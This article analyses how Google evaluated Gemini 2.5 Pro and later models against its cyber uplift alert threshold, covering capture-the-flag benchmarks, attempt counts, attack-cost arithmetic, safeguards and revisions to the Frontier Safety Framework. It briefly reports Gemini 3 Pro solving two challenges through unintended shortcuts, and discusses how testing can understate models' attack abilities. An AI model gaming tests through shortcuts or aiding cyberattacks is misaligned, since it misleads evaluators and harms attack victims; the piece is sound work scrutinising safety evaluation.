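# Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Cyber Uplift Alert Threshold in Google's 2025 Safety Reporting

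## What did Google mean by an alert threshold for cyber uplift?

Gemini 2.5 Pro is a large language model that Google released in 2025, first as an experimental version in March and then as a preview in May. Google tests its most capable models for abilities that could help someone do severe harm, including through cyberattacks. The 9 May edition of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), a public summary of the model's performance and safety testing, reported that the model had reached an "alert threshold" for a capability level called Cyber Uplift Level 1, but not the level itself. Google added that a revision in the next few months might reach it. In July, Google's technical report on the model family, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), repeated both findings for versions up to the one released on 17 June.

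### How the framework works

These terms come from the Frontier Safety Framework (FSF), which contains Google's AI laboratory Google DeepMind's rules for detecting and handling severe risks from its strongest models. Version 2.0, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), came out on 4 February 2025 and applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Google identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then asks what minimum abilities a model would need for each. That minimum is a critical capability level (CCL), at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Version 2.0 has CCLs for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for the acceleration of AI research, and for models that undermine human control. Google describes its choice of levels as conservative and acknowledges that it is unclear how far they would translate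 into real-world harm.

Google can't stage real attacks on a power grid to see whether a model makes them cheaper, so it uses early warning evaluations, which are tests that show how close a model is to a CCL. For these tests it sets an alert threshold, a result below the CCL which signals that a model may reach the CCL before the next round of testing. The testers give the model scaffolding (software that lets it plan, run commands and use tools) because the people who later build on the model will do the same. Google intends to test regularly, and also whenever a model looks exceptionally stronger than its predecessors. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses it more closely and prepares a response plan.

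Google sets its alert thresholds "significantly below" the CCLs and treats them as internal, and the model card gives no figure for the cyber threshold. Google's first *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024, was more specific. It aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning. Effective compute is a single measure that combines model size, data, algorithmic progress and computing power. The alert was meant to trigger before a model came within one of these intervals of a CCL. Version 2.0 of the framework replaces the intervals with the word "regularly".

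*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Google 10% for evaluation frequency because Google had not described its safety buffer or explained what determines how often it tests. The paper assessed a later version of the FSF, but the sentence it quoted about the buffer appears word for word in version 2.0.

### Why the buffer should hold, and when it would fail

The distance between the alert threshold and the CCL is the safety buffer. It lets Google infer that if today's model stays under the threshold, models developed before the next regular test should stay under the CCL. In May, Google wrote that it "can assume" this. By July, *Gemini 2.5* said only that those models were "unlikely" to reach the CCL.

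Google does use results from earlier models to infer that later ones are safe. Results for Gemini 2.0 had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 would not reach any CCL, and for the May preview of 2.5 Pro it mostly relied on its findings from the March version. Cyber uplift was the exception. The March version had reached the alert threshold, so Google ran a subset of the cyber tests again. The most practical meaning of the alert is that Google can no longer presume the next version is safe without testing it.

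All of this assumes that general AI capabilities grow fairly smoothly and predictably with computing power, research effort and data, without large sudden jumps relative to those inputs. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper by Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind, calls this assumption approximate continuity. It allows for some jumps, provided that they don't take a model from very poor at a task to reliable in one step, that they are rare enough to handle one by one, and that each stays within a narrow skill, so that the model's other weaknesses still limit an attacker.

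The evidence for the assumption is decent. Shah and colleagues cite work that predicted scores on broad benchmarks to within 20 percentage points across a tenfold increase in computing power. Scores on individual tasks are less predictable, but in the literature they searched, most jumps were below 50 points, and they found only a few cases of a model going from guessing to scoring above 90%.

Shah and colleagues claim that capability grows smoothly relative to inputs, but they explicitly make no claim about progress per month. If a laboratory uses much more computing power, or if AI begins to do the research, capability can rise quickly in calendar time while still growing smoothly relative to inputs. A test schedule based on effective compute, as in version 1.0, would speed up along with the inputs, whereas a schedule of regular intervals relies on the promise of extra tests when progress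 looks exceptional. Those tests will only be timely if someone anticipates the jump. The graders raised roughly the same objection, that by the time anyone notices a jump, it may already be too large for the mitigations to catch up.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes two ways a buffer of this kind can fail. Barnett and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies catastrophic risk from AI, and their paper covers version 1.0 along with other companies' policies. The gap between the warning sign and the dangerous ability may be smaller than the developer thought, so that a model crosses it between two tests. Worse, the dangerous ability may arrive together with its supposed precursor, or without it, leaving no warning period.

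Shah and colleagues' best evidence comes from cybersecurity. On CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of one class of vulnerability. Project Naptime, a Google research effort, then gave the same model better scaffolding, and the figure rose to 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several attempts. This is a problem for a safety buffer because a test can understate a model's abilities if the testers don't think to supply the right tools. Shah and colleagues concede that if outsiders discover a technique that greatly strengthens a model already on sale, users gain abilities that no safety test has covered.

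For misuse, the damage may be limited. Barnett and Thiergart accept that sufficiently thorough tests could still catch a dangerous ability that appears suddenly, as long as the tests happen before release and nobody has stolen the model in the meantime. But the developer would then have to test the model it is about to release, and a buffer is meant to make some of those tests unnecessary.

### Helping an attacker and replacing one

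Version 2.0 has two cyber levels, and the alert concerned only Cyber Uplift Level 1. A model reaches this level when it can significantly assist high-impact cyberattacks, "resulting in overall cost/resource reductions of an order of magnitude or more", which means an attack would take at most a tenth of the money or other resources. Google's examples of high-impact attacks include stealing or deleting sensitive information from organisations with strong security, disrupting their key systems, and producing predictable, large-scale effects on critical national infrastructure.

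The comparison is with a fixed baseline, an attacker who has the AI technology and tools of 2024. Only help beyond what chatbots gave attackers in 2024 counts towards the factor of ten, so a series of modest revisions could together produce the full reduction.

A model reaches Cyber Autonomy Level 1 if it can drastically reduce the cost of end-to-end attacks on organisations with a limited security posture, for example by fully automating them. An end-to-end attack is one carried through to the point of damage, such as the loss of critical information or the disabling of key systems.

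The uplift and autonomy levels imply different attackers. Google had in mind, for uplift, fairly well-resourced groups that already attack critical businesses, governments and infrastructure, and that could do so more often if each attempt cost less. People would remain in charge, and the model would make them faster. The autonomy level concerns weak targets that individuals with limited expertise can already attack. The model would do the work itself, so the number of attacks would no longer depend on how many people are willing to carry them out.

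Version 1.0 had no uplift level in this sense. Its counterpart covered models that could enable an amateur to carry out a sophisticated and severe attack. Under version 2.0, a model can reach the CCL by lowering the cost of expert work, even if it turns no novice into an expert.

A model that cannot finish an attack by itself cannot replace a hacker, but it may still be a very good assistant. Google therefore used its older hacking exercises to judge only autonomy, and built a newer set of challenges as a proxy for uplift.

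### What a tenfold cut would take

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) explains why Google DeepMind measures danger in money. Advanced attacks need time, expertise and infrastructure, and some stages, such as finding a previously unknown software flaw, can take experts months. These requirements have kept complex attacks in the hands of well-funded groups, but AI lowers that barrier if it does part of the work. The paper distinguishes capability uplift, where more people become able to launch sophisticated attacks, from throughput uplift, where attacks grow in scale and speed.

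Suppose an attack costs $1 million, and AI removes the entire cost of phases that make up 60% of the total. The attacker still pays $400,000. That is a large saving, but it cuts the cost by a factor of only 2.5, far less than the CCL's factor of ten. To bring the cost down to $100,000, AI would have to remove 90% of the original cost.

Real assistance rarely makes a phase free. If AI makes phases with a share *p* of the total cost *s* times cheaper, the whole attack becomes cheaper by a factor of

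1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*).

If *p* is 0.9 and *s* is 10 (again, invented numbers), the assisted phases cost $90,000 instead of $900,000, the other phases still cost $100,000, and the total falls from $1 million to $190,000. A model that did nine-tenths of the work at a tenth of the price would therefore cut the total cost by a factor of only about 5.3, because the phases that AI cannot help with limit the saving.

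If the cost of an attack fell tenfold, both kinds of uplift would follow. A group with $1 million could pay for ten attacks instead of one, and a group with $100,000 could afford its first.

The arithmetic is also why Rodriguez and colleagues look for bottlenecks, the stages that give attackers the most trouble. They used records of real breaches and experts' estimates of relative costs, and they acknowledge that quantifying such costs is subjective and depends on context. No test measures an attacker's budget directly. *Gemini 2.5* uses success on simulated challenges as a proxy, on the grounds that even partial automation of key skills could reduce the resources needed for sophisticated attacks. The alert threshold is therefore based on test results, while the CCL concerns what attacks cost, so it takes judgement to infer from a model's test results whether it has reached the CCL.

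### What each line triggers

When a model reaches the alert threshold, version 2.0 commits Google to assessing how close the model is to the CCL and analysing the risk, with internal and external experts as needed. Google then draws up a response plan, which a corporate governance body, such as the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, reviews and approves.

Google leaves the contents of the plan open. If the model is still far from the CCL, more testing may be enough. Most plans focus on mitigations, which are security for the model's weights (the learned numbers that hold its abilities) and safeguards against misuse, such as training the model to refuse, filtering requests and detecting abuse. If the available mitigations may not be enough, the plan "may involve" a halt to deployment or further development. In version 1.0, Google had written that in a comparable case it "would" either halt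 or add further protocols, such as more precise tests.

Reaching the CCL itself triggers firmer duties. Google must develop safeguards and a safety case, which is a documented, assessable argument that it has reduced the model's severe risks to an appropriate level. Google may make the model generally available only after the governance body finds the safety case adequate, and it keeps updating the safety case afterwards. Google defines general availability as public deployment for production use without significant restrictions, so the rule as written does not cover a restricted release. Google also aims to share information with government authorities if a model at a CCL poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety.

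Anyone who steals the model's weights can strip out the safeguards and run it unsupervised. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, defined five security levels for protecting weights, and Google recommends the second-lowest, SL2, for both cyber CCLs. According to *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, SL1 roughly protects against amateurs, SL3 against cybercrime syndicates or insiders, and SL5 against a nation state that has made the developer its priority target.

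Google recommends going no higher than SL2 for cyber uplift because cyber defence may also improve as models reach these levels, making AI-assisted attacks less effective. The net harm from a theft is therefore ambiguous, and stricter security would slow innovation. Google recommends SL3 for models that accelerate AI research and SL4 for models that automate it. The argument for SL2 is weaker for cyber uplift than for the chemical and biological level, where Google also recommends SL2 but can argue that the low-resourced actors it worries about are unlikely to steal weights. Google describes the attackers behind Cyber Uplift Level 1 as fairly well-resourced, so it can't make the same argument there, and its recommendation depends almost entirely on defenders keeping up.

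Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) calls the security of advanced models a collective-action problem, because one developer's precautions lose much of their value if others do not take them. The framework therefore presents such measures as recommendations to the industry, and Google warns that its own adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols".

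## What did Google test, and how close did Gemini 2.5 Pro come?

Google gave Gemini 2.5 Pro two sets of capture-the-flag challenges. In each challenge, the model had to break into a simulated system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. The challenges are easy to mark because the model either finds the flag or doesn't. The model worked as an agent, so it could run commands and short programs, read the output and try something else. *Gemini 2.5*, Google's technical report, describes the software around the model as a simple harness that prompted it to think about its plan and adjust it.

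Google sorted the challenges into easy (the level of a college student), medium (a graduate student) and hard (an experienced cybersecurity professional).

### The older challenges

Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind described the older set in 2024. Its easy part is InterCode-CTF, introduced in *InterCode* (2023) as 100 tasks from picoCTF, a hacking competition for students. Google first used 81 of these tasks, then dropped five that needed internet access, leaving 76. Google wrote the medium challenges itself and took the hard ones from Hack the Box, a hacking training site.

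Google used this set to judge only autonomy because the challenges cover only some phases of an attack, and a model that fails them might still save a human a lot of time on other phases.

The March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 75 of the 76 easy challenges, 10 of the 13 medium ones and 1 of the 13 hard ones. The figures in *Gemini 2.5* are 74, 11 and 1. Google concluded that these tests gave "little signal" on how the 2.5 models compared with earlier ones. Gemini 2.0 had already done about as well on the easy and medium challenges, so there was almost no room left to improve. The hard challenges, from Hack the Box, were so difficult that a model could get a good deal better and still solve only one.

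Phuong and colleagues reported a 29% success rate on InterCode-CTF in 2024. By December of that year, *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024) reported 95%, using straightforward prompting and a plain agent design. The paper attributed the gap to earlier testers not drawing out everything their models could do. Newer models may explain part of it, but Project Naptime had found a similar effect, and Google used a simple harness for its newer challenges too.

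### Where the key skills came from

Google needed a different test for uplift, and Rodriguez and colleagues supplied the method. They started from more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with other records of real incidents. From these they picked seven types of attack that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI, including phishing, malware and denial of service. They also divided attacks into seven phases, from reconnaissance (learning about the target) and weaponization (preparing the tools) to "actions on objectives" (the theft or damage the attacker came for).

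Rodriguez and colleagues next studied where attackers spend their resources. Ten offensive security experts at Google looked at thirteen major attacks since 2010, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds. Each expert took two attacks and estimated how much work and money a median Google security expert would need to repeat each phase without AI. A second expert then reviewed or compared the estimates. The researchers converted the working days into dollars at a salary of $500,000, and counted a phase as a bottleneck if it accounted for at least 10% of the total.

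Weaponization was a bottleneck in nine of the thirteen attacks and accounted for 36% of the cost on average. Reconnaissance was a bottleneck in seven and accounted for 19%. Actions on objectives had the third-largest share, at 18%, although this falls to 11% without SolarWinds, an outlier.

These averages give a sense of how demanding Cyber Uplift Level 1 is. If AI made weaponization and reconnaissance free, the cost of an average attack would fall by about 55%, making it only 2.2 times cheaper. For a tenfold reduction, AI would have to eliminate the entire cost of the five most expensive of the seven phases. Rodriguez and colleagues don't make this calculation, and it is only rough because it relies on estimated costs for thirteen famous attacks.

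Google tested the skills that matter at the bottlenecks with 50 challenges from the private library of a company called Pattern Labs. The challenges aren't public, so a model is less likely to have seen the solutions in training. Some involve finding and exploiting a flaw in a single machine, some avoiding detection, and others working through a simulated network. For the key skills benchmark, Google grouped the skills into reconnaissance, tool development, tool usage and operational security, which means staying hidden during and after an attack. Two of the 50 are trivial and check whether a model can follow instructions, which is probably why Google's later documents count 48.

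Rodriguez and colleagues tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, a smaller and earlier model, on the challenges. It solved 11 of the 50: both trivial ones, 4 of 8 easy, 4 of 28 medium and 1 of 12 hard. It did best at operational security, with a 40% success rate, and worst at exploiting vulnerabilities, with about 6%. It often made simple errors in its commands, fell back on generic strategies, or got stuck trying small variations of something that hadn't worked.

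They judged that the model could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities, and that current AI mainly helped with speed and scale. On 2 April 2025, *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI* (Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa, 2025) gave the public a similar reassurance about "present-day AI models". By then Google had released the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which passed the alert threshold. The two findings are compatible, since a model can pass that threshold without giving attackers breakthrough capabilities, but the published results came from a much weaker model than the best one Google offered at the time.

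### The scores

Google published three sets of key skills results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, two in the May model card and one in the technical report.

| Difficulty | March version | May version | Technical report (versions up to 5 June) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 6/8 | 5/8 | 7/8 |
| Medium | 11/28 | 13/28 | 14/28 |
| Hard | 4/12 | 4/12 | 6/12 |
| Total | 21/48 | 22/48 | 27/48 |

Google said the March and May versions performed roughly equally. The May version solved two more medium challenges and one fewer easy one, a difference that chance alone could produce.

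The later result is better, especially on the hard challenges, where Google wrote that the model showed "surprisingly high aptitude". It's not clear how much of the improvement came from a better model. The model card doesn't give the number of attempts behind its cyber scores, so the model may have had more attempts the second time. The technical report may also have combined versions. In August, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), which covers a related model, treated the May and 5 June variants of 2.5 Pro as one group, with 50 attempts for each. If the technical report did the same, a challenge would count as solved if either variant solved it. There were only twelve hard challenges, so a couple of lucky runs could raise the score from four to six.

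Google also checked the tests for faults. It read samples of the model's attempts, used AI to watch for obvious cheating, and found nothing it thought would invalidate the results. However, Google names only the three older collections in its account of the cyber checks and omits the key skills benchmark, which served as the proxy for uplift.

### One success is enough

Google counts a challenge as solved if at least one attempt succeeds. If the model has a chance *p* of succeeding on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving the challenge within *n* attempts is

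1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a model succeeds at a challenge 5% of the time, it has a 40% chance of getting credit for it with 10 attempts, 79% with 30, and 92% with 50. If all twelve hard challenges were like this, it would solve about five of them with 10 attempts each and about eleven with 50.

Google didn't give every model the same number of attempts, which makes their results harder to compare. In *Gemini 2.5*, Gemini 2.5 Pro had 30 to 50 attempts at each key skills challenge and the other models had 10 to 30, depending on how complex the challenge was. The extra attempts make little difference on challenges that a model solves half the time or can never solve. They matter on challenges that a model rarely solves, which probably include many of the hard ones. Google disclosed the numbers of attempts but didn't warn that they affect the comparison. It did warn that the Gemini 2.0 results weren't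 directly comparable, because it had left out five challenges for Gemini 2.0 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro is very likely better at these tasks than its predecessors, but the chart probably exaggerates the improvement.

For its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI ran each capture-the-flag exercise 16 times and reported pass@12, the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. It then compared that figure with results for its earlier models.

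There is a good case for allowing many attempts in a safety test, as long as every model gets them. Attackers can also run a model fifty times, and it may cost them very little. If testers stop after one attempt, they will miss abilities that a patient attacker would find. Missing an ability is also worse than raising a false alarm, because it could lead to a serious attack rather than some extra testing.

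The scoring is too generous in other respects. Real defenders may notice the first failed attempt, and a real system doesn't reset itself for the second. An attacker may also struggle to tell which of fifty outputs worked, whereas in these challenges finding the flag confirms success immediately. A success rate per attempt, alongside the number of challenges solved, would have let readers judge how reliably the model succeeds as well as how much it can solve. Google gave such rates for some of its tests of whether the model could undermine oversight, but not for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the key skills benchmark.

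### Does Google's verdict follow?

Google's argument in the May model card is roughly that the hard challenges are representative of real-world scenarios and the model struggles with most of them, so it lacks some of the skills that real operations need and has not reached the CCL.

The hard challenges are only partly representative of real attacks. Experts set the difficulty levels by judgement and by comparison with public tasks, so "hard" refers to the skill an attacker would need. But Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that capture-the-flag exercises are simplified, often with a single target instead of the complex company network a real attacker would face. In November, Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) described these challenges as tests of individual bottleneck tasks. A model could therefore do well on them and still be unable to combine the tasks into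 a whole attack. By then Google had helped develop a second, more realistic set that simulates whole attacks.

Failed challenges are weaker evidence of limited uplift than of limited autonomy. The model works alone in every challenge, while uplift is about what a person can do with the model's help. A model that gets nine-tenths of the way through a hard challenge and then stalls scores zero, but an expert might finish the job in an hour. Such partial progress could still provide uplift if even partial automation saves attackers resources, as Google assumes when it uses the benchmark as a proxy.

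A more direct test would give some security professionals the model and others only the AI tools of 2024, then compare how long they take and how much they spend. Google reported no such test for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The scores also don't measure cost. Rodriguez and colleagues had proposed to record how long the AI took compared with a human, how reliably it succeeded, how much expertise the user still needed and how easily the AI could repeat the task on other targets. They wanted to combine these into a "cost differential score". But for Gemini 2.0 Flash, they published solve rates and a heat map of possible savings. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google published solve rates by difficulty but not by skill, so outsiders can't match them to the phases of an attack that cost attackers the most.

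According to the Deep Think model card, cybersecurity experts decide whether the model has reached the CCL by reviewing both its scores and the records of individual attempts. This is sensible because the records show near misses that don't appear in the scores. In November, Google added that the challenges should help it estimate the average cost reduction for attackers, and that it interprets them using estimates of what each phase of an attack costs. It gave no such estimate for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so outsiders have to rely on the experts' judgment.

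Google was probably still right that Gemini 2.5 Pro was below the CCL. A model that solves half of the professional-level tasks, and needs up to 50 attempts, seems unlikely to cut the cost of an attack by 90%. This is a better reason for that conclusion than the number of hard challenges the model failed, and Google later judged that Gemini 3 Pro was also below the CCL, even though it solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges.

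It is harder to say how close Gemini 2.5 Pro came. The model card gave no figure for the cyber alert threshold, and Google doesn't appear to have published one since. For its AI research tests, Google explained that the threshold is a specific average score across all the challenges and is above human performance, but it gave no such explanation for cyber uplift. The March version solved 21 of 48 challenges, including four hard ones, and crossed the cyber alert threshold, but readers can't tell by how much. There is also no published measure of how far that result was from the CCL.

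Google changed how it described the results as the scores rose, but kept the same verdict. In May it wrote that the model struggled with "most" of the hard challenges, which was accurate because the model had failed eight of twelve. *Gemini 2.5* changed this to "many" because the model had by then failed only six. The later discussion of the results also omits the May card's statement that the model lacked some of the skills for real-world operations.

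### Outside testers

Google also had outside groups test the May preview. According to *Gemini 2.5*, they had black-box access for several weeks, so they could send the model prompts and read its answers but couldn't examine its inner workings. They could turn the safety filters down or off, as far as any user of Google's developer platform could. Google paid the groups for their time and had them devise their own methods. It described them as civil society and commercial organisations but didn't name them.

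The cyber testers looked at both capability uplift and throughput uplift, and their tests went beyond searching for flags. They built simulated company networks with realistic flaws, and made some tasks harder with noisy data, missing information or active defences. They also tested attack planning and social engineering, which means manipulating people rather than machines.

Google published very little of what the outside groups found. It reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro was a capable model for cybersecurity tasks and showed a "marked increase" in ability over Gemini 1.5 Pro. Google gave no scores, and the comparison skips the 2.0 generation, so it can't show how much of the increase was new in 2.5. Google also doesn't say whether the outside testers thought the model was near the CCL. Google's own specialists rated the severity of the outputs and noted whether any crossed a CCL. The outside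 groups never tested the generally released version, so their work can't confirm the rise from four hard challenges to six.

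## What did Google do in response, and where do its later models stand?

After Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold, Google announced that it would test its models' cyber abilities more often and speed up its work on mitigations. These two measures are the public part of its response plan. Google wrote in the Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model card on 1 August 2025 that it had deployed mitigations and was "continuing to test at a higher frequency".

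Google doesn't appear to have published the plan itself, and its framework doesn't require it to. Even Google's stated aim of informing government authorities applies only to models that have reached a CCL.

Google has documented its testing better than its mitigations. It published cyber findings for new models in August and November 2025 and in February and May 2026, each time concluding that the model had not reached the CCL. For both 2026 models, it said it ran additional cyber tests because earlier models had passed the alert threshold.

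It is harder to check whether Google tests more often than it used to. It hasn't said how often it tested before the alert, and it would have had to test major new models anyway. One set of findings every three months is no more frequent than the schedule in version 1.0 of the FSF, which aimed for a test after every three months of fine-tuning. Google may run many tests that it doesn't publish.

### Deep Think and its safeguards

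Deep Think is a version of Gemini 2.5 that works on several hypotheses in parallel before it answers. Google ran its full set of safety tests on the model because it differed so much from 2.5 Pro.

On the key skills benchmark, Deep Think solved 6 of 8 easy challenges, 17 of 28 medium ones and 4 of 12 hard ones. Its total of 27 matches the one Google had reported in Gemini 2.5 Pro's technical report, but its hard score is two lower. Google had since made a few of the challenges more realistic, and therefore harder, which lowered the scores of older models. On the revised set, Google found that Deep Think did better than 2.5 Pro. On the older hacking exercises, Deep Think solved 73 of 76 easy challenges, all 13 medium ones and 3 of 13 hard ones. In interim results, outside testers found its cyber abilities similar to those of previous models.

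Google concluded that Deep Think still met the alert threshold for Cyber Uplift Level 1 and had reached neither of the two cyber CCLs.

The long account of safeguards in the same model card concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. Google describes measures to stop the model giving dangerous answers, automated monitoring with human review of suspicious conversations, bans for abusive accounts, and teams that try to break through these defences. For cyber misuse, Google says only that it has deployed mitigations.

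The difference arose because Google had ruled out that Deep Think had reached the cyber level but could not at first rule out the CBRN level, so it prepared a safety case for CBRN. Some of the CBRN measures might also catch would-be hackers, but Google doesn't claim this, and the specialists it names as reviewers are CBRN experts. Google said its protection of the model's weights already matched RAND's SL2, the level it recommended for Cyber Uplift Level 1, so in this one respect it was ready for a model at the cyber CCL.

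By November, when it released Gemini 3 Pro, Google was describing its cyber safeguards in more detail. Google trains the model to follow safety guidelines and filters what users send. It counts concrete help with an attack as a violation but allows general, educational and defensive help, such as analysis of publicly known flaws. Google judged that these measures "substantially reduce the risk posed". It published no refusal rates and no figures on how often its testers got past the safeguards, so outsiders must rely on Google's own judgment that they work.

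### Gemini 3 Pro and the harder challenges

Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the key skills benchmark, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. In two of those 11, it used an unintended shortcut. Google counted both because its experts, after reading the records, thought the model could probably have solved the challenges as intended, since the shortcuts made them only slightly easier. Without those two, the score would be 9 of 12, still a clear improvement.

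Part of the improvement may come from Google giving Gemini 3 Pro more steps per attempt than the 40 it allowed older models, along with some added tools, including web search in every environment. But Gemini 2.5 Pro had a slight advantage in the number of attempts, with 100 at each challenge compared with 75 for Gemini 3 Pro. A model that succeeds at a challenge 1% of the time has a 63% chance of getting credit with 100 attempts and a 53% chance with 75.

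Google warns that a strict comparison isn't possible and says it would rather measure its newest models accurately than keep the test the same. That is a sensible priority for a safety test, but Google could also have rerun Gemini 2.5 Pro with the new tools to show how much of the jump from 6 to 11 came from the model.

In May, Google argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro struggled with most of the hard challenges. It could no longer argue this about Gemini 3 Pro, and instead relied on a second set of 13 challenges, none of which the model could complete. Google called these results preliminary.

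Google expected the first set would soon be too easy to measure its models' growing abilities, so it developed the second set with the outside company that had helped with the first. The second set simulates whole attacks, in which the model must complete several stages in sequence, while the first mostly tests single bottleneck tasks. The second set also covers all seven types of attack that Rodriguez and colleagues had singled out. Google also retired the older hacking exercises, which by then added little information.

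Google had to replace the old test at some point, because a benchmark on which a model scores 11 out of 12 can't measure the next model. The timing does look convenient, since Google changed the test just as its model was about to exhaust the old one, and the new test supported the same verdict as before. But Google also reported the old score alongside the new one and used the old score to conclude that the model was above the alert threshold. A company that wanted to hide the progress could have dropped the first set altogether.

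A more serious problem is that Google never said in advance what score on either set would indicate the CCL. If it had written in May 2025 that solving 11 hard challenges would not be enough, the verdict in November would have been much more convincing. It could still specify a score for the second set.

In the second set, as in the first, the model works without human help, which is a weakness in a test of uplift. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that an attack has four stages and a model gets through each one in a fifth of its attempts. It would complete all four in one attempt out of 625 on average. With 75 attempts per challenge, it would have an 11% chance of solving any one such challenge and about a 20% chance of failing all thirteen. An expert who could save the model's progress after each stage would need only about 20 tries on average to complete the attack.

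A score of 0 out of 13 is therefore good evidence that Gemini 3 Pro could not replace a skilled attacker in these scenarios, but weaker evidence that it would not save such an attacker a lot of money. Scores for each stage would help, but Google hasn't published any. Unnamed outside testers found that the model was faster than people at some well-defined tasks but still had trouble with harder tasks.

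### The cyber level changes

Google released version 3.0 of the FSF on 22 September 2025, between Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind (2025) said that the new version drew partly on lessons from applying the earlier ones. A model now reaches Cyber Uplift Level 1 if it gives enough help with high-impact cyberattacks "for additional expected harm at severe scale". The definition no longer includes a tenfold cut in cost.

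Expected harm depends on how many attacks people attempt, how often they succeed and how much damage each success does. Suppose attackers attempt one type of attack 100 times a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victims $50 million, for an expected harm of $100 million a year. If AI makes the attack three times cheaper and attackers try three times as often, the expected harm rises to $300 million, even though the cost of the attack has fallen by much less than a factor of ten. If AI makes a different attack ten times cheaper but hardly anyone wants to carry it out, the expected harm barely changes. A model could therefore reach the old level without reaching the new one, or the reverse.

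The new definition is closer to what people care about but harder for outsiders to check, because Google gives no figure for "severe scale" and acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective. Under the old definition, an outsider could at least have tried to estimate whether a model made attacks ten times cheaper.

Cost still matters in practice because Google uses estimates of attackers' costs to interpret its cyber tests. But it published no figure for how much Gemini 3 Pro would reduce those costs.

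The baseline also changed. Version 2.0 compared an attacker who has the new model with one who has the AI tools of 2024. Version 3.0 uses an attacker with no generative AI as the baseline. If an attack costs $1 million without AI, $800,000 with the tools of 2024 and $100,000 with a new model, the new model reduces the cost by a factor of eight under the old baseline and ten under the new one. This change alone makes the CCL easier to reach. Nobody outside Google can say whether the level as a whole became stricter or looser, because that also depends on what counts as severe.

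Google dropped Cyber Autonomy Level 1 from version 3.0 of the framework and gives no reason there, so the last published finding on that level is the one for Deep Think. The only remaining cyber level is the uplift level. It mentions only high-impact attacks, so it's unclear whether a model that could automate large numbers of small attacks on weak targets would reach it.

Version 3.0 also sets out how the verdict affects deployment. If a model has reached no CCL, Google treats its severe risk as acceptable for deployment. Google may still add safeguards, as it did for Gemini 3 Pro, but the FSF doesn't require a cyber safety case. If a model has reached the CCL, Google may take into account what other companies already offer. Its release adds less risk if a rival's model is just as capable and less well protected. This reasoning is reasonable for a single release, but if every developer follows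 it, they will all end up with the standard of the least careful one.

### Version 3.1 and the alert threshold

Version 3.1 followed on 17 April 2026. It kept the definition of the cyber level, but Google raised the recommended security for models at that level from SL2 to "Security Level 2+". This adds protection against insiders and well-resourced attackers outside government, through measures such as background checks, dedicated insider-risk teams and round-the-clock incident response. Google still says that well-resourced state actors might want such a model, but it continues to argue that better cyber defence makes even higher security unnecessary.

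Google also introduced tracked capability levels, which cover risks that are significant but not severe. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside assessment, supports them because they require some risk management before a model reaches a CCL. Google set one for CBRN risks and one for models that might undermine human control, but none for cyber, even though cyber is the only area in which it reported that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached an alert threshold.

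Google also now writes that its response plan may include "updating the alert threshold" if a model reaches the threshold but is still far from the CCL and its risks remain acceptable. Under version 3.0, Google could already adjust a threshold if rapid progress had made the safety buffer too small. The new wording covers the opposite case, in which a model triggers the alert too early.

There is a good argument for letting Google change the threshold: if every new model passes it, passing no longer distinguishes a model that is close to the CCL from one that isn't. But a company can also change a threshold to avoid a warning, and since Google doesn't publish the cyber threshold, outsiders wouldn't notice unless Google told them. Google could avoid most of this problem by reporting, for a while, whether each new model passes the old threshold and whether it passes the new one.

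Google has changed how it describes the distance between its alert thresholds and the CCLs. In 2025 it wrote that it set the thresholds "significantly below" the CCLs, but in the glossary of version 3.1 it writes that it sets them "marginally earlier". It doesn't say whether it moved any thresholds or only changed the wording. If it moved them closer to the CCLs, an alert now leaves less time to prepare.

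A verdict from 2025 is therefore difficult to compare with one from 2026. The scores on the first set of hard challenges are roughly comparable, and they show a large improvement from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro. But the meaning of "CCL not reached" has changed, because the level has a new definition and a new baseline. Google originally warned that a revision of Gemini 2.5 Pro might soon make serious attacks ten times cheaper. Since September 2025, it has judged its models by the new definition, so its later verdicts don't establish that none of them can do this.

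### The models of 2026

The record since the first alert is as follows.

| Model | Date | FSF version | Alert threshold | Cyber Uplift Level 1 | Published cyber evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | August 2025 | 2.0 | Reached | Not reached | Scores on all challenges |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 3.0 | Reached | Not reached | 11/12 hard, 0/13 end-to-end |
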